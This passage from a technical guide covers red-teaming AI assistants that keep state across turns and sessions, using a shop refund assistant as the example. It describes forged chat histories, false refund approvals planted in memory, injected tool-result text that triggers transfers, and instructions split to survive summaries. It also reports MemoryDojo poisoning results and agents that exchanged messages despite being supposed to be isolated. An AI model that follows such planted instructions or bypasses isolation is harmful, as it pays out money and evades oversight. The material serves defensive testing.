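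The tester still has to choose the right records. If the assistant can also issue vouchers, a check that covers only card payments would miss a $180 voucher. The approval must come from a record the assistant can't edit. If the assistant promises a refund but never pays it, the shop may face an angry customer, so the harness should save a separate verdict on the assistant's replies.

*NRT-Bench* applies the same idea to a simulated nuclear control room staffed by AI agents, to test whether an attacker can drive the plant into a physically unsafe state. When harm exists only in text, *TurnFlow* uses a compromise in which a model picks out the relevant statements in the reply and ordinary code compares them with the lists of required and forbidden elements. The model can still misread the reply, but the lists, rather than the model, determine what counts as a pass.

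### The refund test in all three forms

The tester runs each form 50 times, using the starting state, payment check and clean-up from the first table. The results below are invented.

For the static transcript, the tester takes a recorded conversation in which a customer asks last month's version of the assistant how refunds work, then asks what staff consider before approving a large one, then says that one of the listed reasons applies. The assistant agrees and describes a full refund. The harness loads these three turns into a test copy of the product and sends the customer's fourth message, which asks the assistant to go ahead. The assistant pays the refund in 11 of the 50 runs, or 22%. This is the failure rate once the conversation has reached that point, and the test doesn't measure how often the current version would get there.

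For the scripted replay, the harness starts an empty conversation and sends the same four customer messages, waiting for a live reply to each. In 14 of the 50 runs, the assistant asks for a photo of the fault instead of agreeing, so the scripted request to go ahead refers to nothing, and the harness marks the run as off-script. The assistant pays in 3 of the other 36 runs, or 8%. The tester should report all three numbers, because reporting only "3 of 50" would count the off-script runs as evidence of safety.

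For the adaptive test, the harness gives an attacking model the goal and the five-message limit. The attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, and the harness stops the run if the payment record shows a failure. When the assistant asks for a photo, the attacker can offer an explanation or change the subject. The assistant pays in 12 of 50 runs, or 24%.

| Form | Live replies in 50 runs | Wrong refunds |
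|---|---|---|
| Static transcript | 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Scripted replay | 200 | 3 of 36 valid runs |
| Adaptive attacker | Up to 250, plus the attacker's own messages | 12 of 50 |

If the shop ran only the replay, it might conclude that the new version had nearly solved the problem. The static result suggests that the assistant is still weak after it has agreed that a refund is due, and the adaptive result shows that an attacker can get the money in an ordinary conversation. The tester would read the 12 successful conversations to confirm this explanation.

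Each form also needs a version with a genuine staff approval on record, in which the assistant *should* pay the refund. Otherwise, an assistant that refused every refund would pass all three tests. Under the *TurnFlow* criteria, an assistant can also fail a scenario by refusing unnecessarily.

### Turning a found attack into a regression test

A regression test checks whether a known fault has come back after a change. An adaptive attacker is poorly suited to this, because it may take a different route each time. The tester can instead convert one of its successes into fixed tests:

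1. Save the whole run, including the starting records, all messages and tool calls, and the versions of every component.
2. Replay the attacker's messages from the same starting state, without the attacker. Suppose the wrong refund occurs in 12 of 40 replays, or 30%. This is the baseline for judging a fix.
3. Find out which parts matter. The tester can remove the earliest messages, as Wei and colleagues did, and repeat each shorter version several times. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes the complementary method of keeping the user's messages fixed and changing one assistant turn at a time.
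4. Save a scripted replay and a static transcript that ends just before the payment. The replay tests the route, and the transcript tests the last decision even if the product no longer takes that route.
5. Add the matching case with a genuine approval.

The full conversation should stay in the test suite beside the shortened one, since a later version of the product may fail only with the longer history.

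Old scripts can keep working on new models. SEMA scripts that had worked on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini 91.1% of the time on AdvBench. But X-Teaming scripts that had worked on a small Qwen model succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B only 37.6% of the time. After a model change, a test may therefore pass because the script doesn't suit the new model, even though the fault remains. It makes sense to run the fixed tests after every change, and the adaptive attacker before each release and whenever the model changes.

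### How many clean runs a pass needs

One run without a wrong refund proves very little. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

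| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The number of clean runs needed depends on what the test is meant to show. For the attack that worked in 30% of replays, nine clean runs are enough to show that the rate has probably fallen, because an unchanged product would pass all nine only 4% of the time ($0.7^9$). But a partial fix that left a 5% failure rate would pass all nine 63% of the time. The shop needs about 300 clean runs to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. Even at 1%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of getting at least one refund.

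Only valid, independent runs count towards $n$. If 14 of 50 replays go off script and the other 36 are clean, the bound is about 8% instead of 6%. If the product returns a stored reply whenever it receives the same text, 300 runs of one static transcript count as one. The bound also applies only to the script and starting state under test, so 300 clean runs of one conversation provide no bound for a differently worded one.

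If the shop moves the approval check into the refund tool, a tester can call the tool directly with no approval, an expired approval and an approval for another order. Ordinary code should give the same answer each time, so a few calls that test the rule's edge cases provide better evidence than hundreds of conversations. Conversational tests are still useful for finding routes that bypass the tool, such as issuing a voucher.

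## Isolating tests and resetting state

Tests must not affect one another, so a harness should remove whatever each test leaves behind. But resetting after every request also deletes any memory the attack planted, so the test can no longer check whether the attack works.

Testers can solve this by isolating whole scenarios instead of single requests, with each scenario containing every session the attack needs. In the shop's memory test, the customer plants the false approval in one chat, asks about parcel sizes in a second, and requests the $180 refund in a third. The harness keeps all state between these sessions, records the verdict, and only then resets everything. The same arrangement works for ordinary software. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, note that pieces of test code that depend on each other can help find bugs,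 and that programmers can wrap them inside one independent test.

### Tests that depend on their order

An order-dependent test can pass or fail depending on which tests run before it. Zhang and colleagues studied 96 such tests, reported in five bug-tracking systems. Of these, 94 caused false alarms by failing in a new order when they should have passed. One Eclipse bug report covered 49 of the tests, and developers investigated it for more than a month before realising that the program was working as intended.

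The other two tests hid a real bug in Apache's CLI library for three years. The program should have set a default value at the start, but did so only when something called a reset function. Both tests failed when run alone, but passed in the usual order because an earlier test had always called the function.

Running the tests in their usual order would have revealed none of the 96 dependences. The sample also includes only problems that somebody noticed and reported. People notice false alarms more easily than hidden bugs, so hidden bugs may be more common than two in 96.

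In *iDFlakies*, Lam, Oei and colleagues (2019) searched 683 Java projects for flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same code. They found 422 in 82 projects and classified 50.5% as order-dependent. Their tool shuffles the tests, and when one fails, it can rerun both the new and original orders. If the test fails again in the new order and passes in the original, the tool classifies it as order-dependent.

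One rerun in each order isn't enough for an AI product. Suppose the assistant pays a wrong refund in 20% of runs, whatever the order. After one failure in a shuffled order, there is a 16% chance ($0.2 \times 0.8$) that the test fails again in that order and then passes in the original order, which would lead the tool to wrongly classify the failure as order-dependent. Lam and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, as the tool first classified 29 tests as order-dependent and later reclassified them. For the shop, the tester has to run each order many times and compare the failure rates.

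### A false finding and a false pass

Suppose test 17 in the shop's suite plants the false approval in the preference memory. The harness then opens a new chat for test 18, the plain request for a $180 refund, but doesn't clear the memory. The assistant reads the leftover note and pays, and the harness reports that a single message defeats the refund rule. The shop's developers send the same message from a clean account, see a refusal and close the report as a mistake, so they miss the memory fault that caused the payment.

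A restriction left over from earlier tests has the opposite effect and lowers the measured failure rate. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and a series of security tests can look like repeated violations. Suppose the shop's fraud software has a similar rule and, after 20 attacks, sends every refund request from the test account to staff. If the assistant's true failure rate is 10%, the first 20 of 100 tests produce about two wrong refunds and the other 80 produce none, so the tester measures a failure rate of about 2%.

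A flagged request can change the model under test. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when a safety check flags certain requests, such as offensive hacking, a less capable model answers instead and stays selected for the rest of the conversation. The checks also cover memory and files, so a hacking prompt left in memory could cause a switch during a harmless later test. Refund tests alone shouldn't trigger these checks, but a suite that also includes hacking tests might. The harness should therefore record which model produced each reply.

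### MemoryDojo as a model protocol

*MemoryDojo*, a benchmark from November 2026, keeps state within a scenario and resets it between scenarios. It has 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 sessions with one task per session. In the basic version, the memory starts empty ($M_0 = \emptyset$), and the sessions run in a fixed order:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

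Before session $t$, the memory system uses the request $x_t$ to retrieve text $c_t$ from the memory left by the previous session. The agent starts with a fresh context window and receives $c_t$ with the request. After the session, the system uses the session record $\tau_t$ to update the memory. This record leaves out $c_t$ so that the system doesn't store old memories again as new ones. The simulated mailboxes, bank accounts and other applications also keep their state between sessions.

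When tasks share state, one legitimate task could make another impossible, for example by deleting a file it needs. The researchers replayed every ordered pair of tasks within each of the four domains (office work, travel, banking and Slack), required both tasks to succeed, and then checked each full sequence. The shop should likewise run each scenario without the attack first.

The attacker adds text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and does nothing after that. The text is meant to make the agent perform a fixed action, such as transferring $10 to a certain account. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 trajectories that stay within one domain. The researchers optimised the attack text separately for each memory system.

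| Memory system | Stored in the first session | Retrieved, share of later sessions | Attack succeeded in the first session | Attack succeeded, share of later sessions | Trajectories with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
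| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

If a tester reset Graphiti after the first session, the optimised attack would appear to succeed 4.3% of the time, although it later succeeded at least once in 30.1% of trajectories. Part of that difference arises because each later session gives the attack another chance. The fairer comparison is the rate per later session, 9.3%, which is still about twice as high. Without optimisation, the attack succeeded more often in the first session than in the average later one on all five systems.

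Some memory tests should start with a memory that already holds conversations. Another set of trajectories began with an average of 48 harmless ones. Letta then retrieved the attack text in 7.9% of later sessions instead of 55.7%, and the attack's success rate in those sessions dropped from about 15% to zero. On Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. A reset has to produce a known state, but that state may contain years of customer preferences, so the shop should run its memory test from both an empty memory and a saved copy of a realistic one.

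Dash and colleagues also measure the memory write and the later retrieval as separate steps in their benchmark, MPBench. MemoryDojo adds a long series of later sessions in which the agent keeps writing new memories.

### Clearing each layer and proving it

To check a reset, the tester can plant invented markers like those in the two-account test, with a different name in each layer. The tester first confirms that a search finds the marker, then resets the product and searches again from the same account. The search question must not contain the marker, because typing "Vemtoril-4182" into a chat puts it back into the conversation history and perhaps into memory.

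| Layer | How to clear it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Thread | Delete it and start another with a new identifier | Ask in the new thread for the marker; try to reopen the old identifier |
| Memory entries | Delete all entries or restore the whole store | Search the store itself and the text retrieved for a related request |
| Searchable past chats | Delete the chats, including archived ones | Ask the assistant to find the earlier chat about parcel lockers |
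| Summaries | Delete the source chats first, then the summary | Search the model's input in a new chat, and again a day later |
| Files | Delete every saved copy, including project files | Search the file library and ask about the file's contents |
| Tool side effects | Restore the order, payment and ticket records; send test emails and payments to simulated services | Search the records and outgoing queues; compare them with the saved originals |
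| Caches (stored results that the product reuses) | Empty them or switch them off in a test copy | Change the marker in a record and ask again, to see whether the old name returns |
| Account-level flags | Use another account, or wait if the restriction expires | Compare a known attack and a permitted request on the used account and a fresh one |

Flags contain no text to search for, so they need a different check, which is to compare the used account with a fresh one. If a known attack works in 30% of runs on the fresh account and in none of 20 runs on the used one, the used account has probably acquired a restriction. Without one, the probability of 20 straight failures would be less than 0.1% ($0.7^{20}$).

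A clean answer from the assistant is weak evidence that the memory is clean. In one *MemoryDojo* run, Graphiti stored the attack text word for word, but the facts it returned for the query did not include it. A different question might have retrieved it. In Memora, a search returned only harmless facts, but the system also added the record of the poisoned session to the agent's input because one of those facts was linked to it. The tester therefore needs to search the stored data, the retrieved items and the complete model input. A search for the exact marker can miss a reworded note, so MemoryDojo also uses a model to look for the attack's meaning.

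Deleting the original note may leave copies behind. In the optimised attacks on A-MEM, 63% of later sessions that retrieved the attack text retrieved at least one entry that a later session had written or altered. Restoring the whole store is safer than deleting entries one by one.

### What deleting a chat or a memory removes

On a public product, a tester can reset state only with the controls the vendor provides. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory created from it, and deleting the memory doesn't remove the information from past chats. To remove it completely, the user also has to check the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete any of the sources. The summary can omit things ChatGPT remembers, so a clean summary does not prove that the reset worked.

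The order of deletion matters too, because if someone turns ChatGPT's memory off and later on again, it may create new memories from chats still in the history. A tester who clears the memory but keeps the chats could find that the false approval has returned the next day. OpenAI also warns that deletions may not take effect immediately.

Files have to be cleared separately from chats. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* notes that deleting a chat does not delete a separately saved file, and that files uploaded to a custom GPT remain until someone deletes the GPT. OpenAI also explains that archiving a chat only hides it.

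Claude also keeps memories after the user deletes the conversation they came from, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Pausing memory keeps the entries for later use, while resetting it permanently deletes them all, including those in projects. Search of past chats has a separate setting. If a tester turns memory off for one chat, that chat still enters the history, and Claude can find it from other chats. According to Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation*, a deleted conversation leaves the visible history immediately but can remain on the company's systems for up to 30 days.

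These rules can change within months. In August 2026, Anthropic's guide warned that turning memory off for an organisation would permanently delete every member's entries. By November, turning memory off kept the entries but hid them from members, and Claude could use them again once an owner turned memory back on. A test script that relied on the August behaviour would now leave every entry in place, and a tester who looked in the settings would find nothing to delete. The marker check should therefore be part of every test run.

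### Fresh accounts, snapshots, temporary chats and shuffling

A new account is the simplest way to start without old chats, memories or warnings, but the product may treat it differently from an established one. Anthropic uses "account trust signals" in its safety checks, and a shop might send every large refund on a new account to staff. A new account could therefore pass a test that a regular customer's account would fail. It may also share more state with the old account than the tester expects. In 2025, Anthropic linked its API warnings to behaviour across the whole API account, so they would still apply to a new test customer under the same account.

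Snapshots, saved copies of the product's stored state, are better for repeated measurements because every run can start with the same orders and the same realistic memory. They require a test copy of the product, and restoring one doesn't reset outside systems, such as the servers of the model provider or the card payment company. A mistake in the snapshot also affects every run. If the tester saved it after someone had planted a note, all 50 runs could give the same wrong result and look reliable. Testers who run several copies at once also need to put a different marker in each to check that the copies are isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanging messages on a shared board, although they were supposed to be isolated.

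Temporary chats suit tests of a single conversation but hide memory attacks. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the "Personalized" version can read existing memories and the "Unpersonalized" version can't, but neither creates or updates any. An attack that tries to plant a memory in a temporary chat will therefore always fail, even if it would work in an ordinary chat. Saving a temporary chat turns it into an ordinary one, which can influence later chats. In rare, high-risk situations, even an unpersonalized chat may use limited safety information from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* calls these records safety summaries. In the new version of Claude, incognito chats also differ from the normal product because they can't create files or run code, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*.

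Testers can reveal a failed reset by shuffling whole scenarios while keeping the sessions within each one in order. If the plain refund test fails only when it follows the memory test, state has leaked between them. A flag that appears after 20 attacks is harder to notice, because it affects whichever scenarios come last and may leave the overall failure rate unchanged from one shuffle to the next. Testers can detect it by comparing failure rates early and late in the run.

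Trying every order is impossible, but at least 82% of the dependences that Zhang and colleagues studied needed no more than two tests to appear. With 40 scenarios, there are 1,560 ordered pairs ($40 \times 39$), and running each pair 20 times would take 31,200 runs. The shop can start by running each scenario that writes to memory, files or orders immediately before the plain refund test, because those pairs are the most likely to interfere.

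## What current guides, tools and developers' reports cover

Guides for testing AI products now mention state, but most leave assessors to work out how to test it. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat et al., 2024) still treats single-turn attacks as the priority for practitioners. OWASP's *AI security testing* now advises running single-turn and multi-turn tests separately, because a product that resists attacks in single messages may still fail over a session.

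### OWASP's testing guides

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides an assessment into four phases: the model in isolation, the controls around it, the whole system, and the product in use by people and agents. The second phase covers session controls and chains of several messages, the third covers persistent state, and the fourth covers agent memory. An assessor hired to test only the model would skip most of these checks.

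OWASP recommends labelling each turn of a multi-turn attack or giving the conversation an identifier, so that the tester can see what each message achieved in context. For agents with memory, it suggests resetting the context, simulating leaks between sessions and overfilling the memory, but it does not say what result to expect. OWASP describes its checklists as techniques rather than a full methodology, and leaves the details on agents to a separate document.

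Another item has testers trace each action back to the input that caused it, and confirm that the product logged the steps in between. This is valuable when testing for memory attacks, because a log of the latest session doesn't include the earlier chat that created the memory. If the shop's assistant pays a refund because of a note it saved three weeks earlier, the tester should be able to trace the payment to the note, and the note to the chat where the customer made the false claim.

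OWASP also recommends repeating each prompt, and gives the example of flagging one that succeeds after 15 attempts. Fifteen attempts are too few to rule out a rare fault, because 15 failed attempts in a row still leave an upper bound of about 18% on the prompt's success rate, by the earlier formula for clean runs.

OWASP's *AI security testing* is more specific about agents. The tester pursues one goal, such as stealing data, across several sessions, and fills the context window to see what fails. The tester also sends crafted calls directly to the layer that controls access to the tools. These calls would expose the shop's main weakness, because its refund limit exists only in the model's instructions. Before any attack, the tester confirms that each control works in normal use, so that a control that was already broken isn't mistaken for one that the attack defeated.

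The page also gives detailed instructions for testing products that search a company's documents and add the passages they find to the model's input. The tester puts a document through the real import process, confirms that a search finds it, and only then checks whether the model acts on it. A memory attack has similar stages, so a tester can adapt this procedure for the shop's preference memory.

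The tester also queries the search index with different users' credentials. If the index returns a passage that the user may not see, the product fails, even if the model leaves the passage out of its reply. After deleting a source document, the tester checks that it is also gone from the index and any cache. This deletion check resembles the marker check for a reset, but it covers only one layer.

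OWASP's procedure for prompt injection is closer to single-request testing. The tester pairs each attack input with a way of detecting success, then runs the set several times with the same model versions, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. The step on repeated runs doesn't mention restoring memory or records between runs, so a tester who followed it literally could let a note planted by one input affect the result of the next.

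OWASP also publishes an AI Testing Guide. Version 1.0 dates from November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP's file list for the guide contains 32 tests, and none of their titles mentions a conversation, a session or memory. Some tests may cover more than their titles suggest, since a third-party summary on skills.cat includes multi-turn conversations in the prompt injection test. But an assessor who chose tests by title could easily leave stateful attacks out of the plan.

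### Shared names for stateful attacks

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main risks for AI agents, has an entry, ASI06, on poisoned memory and context. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises the entry as risky behaviour that appears in other sessions or agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the entry, describes a case that Cisco researchers called MemoryTrap. They found that a routine developer workflow in Claude Code could turn into a persistent prompt injection.

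MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The May version lists 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). The entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers lasting changes to an agent's behaviour and has two sub-entries. *Memory* covers changes that persist into future chats, according to Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the agent entries. *Thread* covers instructions that influence the rest of a chat thread. In a shared Slack channel, for example, one person's message can change how an agent later responds to everyone else.

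MITRE notes that a thread can continue over several sessions, so a tester who closes a chat and reopens it the next day has run a cross-session test, even though the product only had to keep the conversation history. Testing persistent memory requires a new thread. Anyone comparing two reports of "cross-session" tests needs to know which kind of test each team ran.

MITRE's *Manipulate User LLM Chat History* covers attackers who edit or delete messages to hide earlier activity, not those who forge assistant turns. The attacker needs the victim's login token or access to the victim's chat window. MITRE adds that chat windows often load the history only when the user opens them, so an injected prompt may not appear on screen during the conversation. A screenshot could therefore miss the message that caused the harm, so testers should save the server's copy of the history as evidence.

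All of these entries are definitions without test steps. MITRE (2026) has also begun developing attack simulations, and the first scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The supporting code lets testers choose the model, and MITRE plans to connect the code to Caldera, its software for simulating attacks.

### What the tools can carry forward

Palo Alto Networks' *Context-Aware Attack Testing with Multi-Turn Capabilities* describes a commercial tool that can either resend the conversation history with each message or continue a session kept by the product being tested. Documentation like this shows what a tool is meant to do, but not how many faults it finds.

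A wrong session setting can invalidate a test without producing an error. If the product keeps the history on its server but the tool opens a new session for every message, a five-turn attack becomes five single requests, and the product looks safer than it is. To check for this, the tester can give the assistant an invented locker name in the first message and ask for it in the second.

PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, lets testers assemble attacks from reusable parts. They can rewrite and send a single prompt, or use several models to write and refine the messages of a conversation. OWASP recommends PyRIT, but notes that common tools typically specialise in standalone models or web APIs. An assessor using such a tool to test the shop's preference memory would probably have to write extra code to open the later sessions, read the memory store and restore it afterwards. OWASP also warns that tools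 vary widely in how well they judge results, so people still need to review those judgements.

How well a judge works can depend on the subject of the attack, as Promptfoo's plugin for forged conversation histories shows. The plugin fails a product that treats the forged history as genuine. It passes one that refuses the topic, points out the manipulation or denies that it would have made the offer in the history. These criteria don't suit a forged refund approval, because a shop's assistant could well have confirmed a real refund and nothing in the text shows that the approval is forged.

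Some testing companies write their own test cases. AppSec Labs has one for an instruction that an attacker plants in one turn and triggers in a later one. The tester splits the instruction among harmless-looking messages and checks whether the product evaluates each message alone or the accumulated conversation. The tester also checks whether compacting the conversation into a summary keeps the instruction but drops the surrounding text that made it look harmless. For example, a customer might ask the shop's assistant to discuss a fictional shop where refunds need no approval. If the summary keeps the rule but drops the word "fictional", the assistant could later apply that rule to a real order.

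The table sets the guidance beside tools and research benchmarks that can represent each kind of state.

| Kind of state | What guides tell testers to do | Tools and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns, genuine or forged | OWASP: test multi-turn attacks separately; OWASP: track each turn | Palo Alto Networks for live conversations; Promptfoo for forged ones; PyRIT for both |
| A full or summarised context | OWASP: fill the window; AppSec Labs: check what the summary keeps | Chen's benchmark, for lost rules |
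| Persistent memory | OWASP: overfill the memory and trace actions to their source | MemoryDojo |
| Other sessions and users | OWASP: pursue a goal across sessions and query the index as different users | Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, for divided tasks |
| Records changed by tools | OWASP: detect changes in the records and call the tools directly | MemoryDojo's simulated applications |

The last four rows rely on research benchmarks, which come with their own tasks and simulated products. An assessor can reuse the benchmarks' design, but still has to connect it to the shop's memory and order records.

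### Reports from developers and practitioners

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on tests of more than 100 products by Microsoft's AI red team. The team's framework for describing an attack includes the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, and the tactics and techniques they use, with the techniques linked to ATLAS where possible. The system may be a bare model or a complete application, and naming it lets readers tell which one a result applies to.

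In Microsoft's framework, the actor can also be an ordinary user with no hostile intent, so the framework can cover cases like the hospital database, where every user was honest. For a stateful test, the assessor should add the starting state to the description.

OWASP's reporting rules can help readers assess a system card, a developer's published account of how it tested a model. OWASP wants each finding to include the steps to reproduce it and how often it recurred, and the report to name the threats that nobody tested. By this standard, a multi-turn success rate is incomplete without the turn limit, the number of retries and the judge's rule for counting an attack as successful. A card that doesn't mention memory provides no evidence about memory's security. Even a thorough card could not cover the refund tool, preference store and summaries that the shop added to the model.

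The client's permission also limits what an assessor can test. OWASP recommends agreeing beforehand on the systems in scope, the excluded activities, the test environment and how to undo changes. It adds that black-box testing, in which the assessor sees only what a user sees, doesn't suit every product. At the shop, a customer login is enough to test multi-turn attacks and planted notes, but any test that edits a summary needs a test copy of the product.

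Time is another constraint. If each reply takes ten seconds, a five-message conversation takes 50 seconds, and 300 runs in sequence take a little over four hours. OWASP suggests repeating assessments weekly or more often, which is realistic for a few scripts of this kind. If the product updates its notes overnight, each run of a memory test takes at least a day, so the tester would need many isolated accounts or test copies running at once.

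The shop therefore has to choose which attacks to run most often. OWASP ranks findings on agents partly by whether the effect persists across sessions and whether anyone can reverse it. A false approval in memory that leads to an unrecoverable refund is serious on both counts, so it should get more runs than an attack that only makes the assistant rude. OWASP also warns testers not to dismiss rare but high-impact outcomes just because they seldom see them.

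OWASP quotes NIST, the US standards agency, as saying that the quality of red teaming depends on the team's background and expertise. For the refund tests, the team needs someone who knows which approvals are valid, because neither an outside assessor nor a model judge can work that out from the chat.

### Where the guidance is thinnest

Compaction gets little attention for the size of the problem. OWASP recommends filling the context window, which would trigger compaction in many products but wouldn't show whether a missing rule caused the failure. AppSec Labs' test case checks whether a hostile instruction survives compaction, so it could miss the ordinary loss of rules that Chen measured.

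There is also little guidance on resetting. OWASP suggests resetting the context as one way to look for memory faults, and its advice on document search includes checking deletion. Neither is a procedure for a full reset between scenarios, so the assessor has to build one.

For tasks split across sessions, the most relevant advice is about monitoring. OWASP suggests grouping prompts by user and session, so that many small attempts show up as an unusual pattern even if each stays below the alert threshold. If attacks trigger no alert, the assessor should report that as a finding. The shop can test its alerts by asking the three questions about the former partner's order from three unrelated accounts. Grouping by user would probably miss this attack.

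Contamination between honest users is the easiest case to overlook. MITRE's entries on context poisoning and chat history all describe an adversary's actions, so an assessor who plans tests from such a catalogue will find no technique for cases where one user's harmless preference carries over to a colleague. The assessor has to add the two-account comparison separately.
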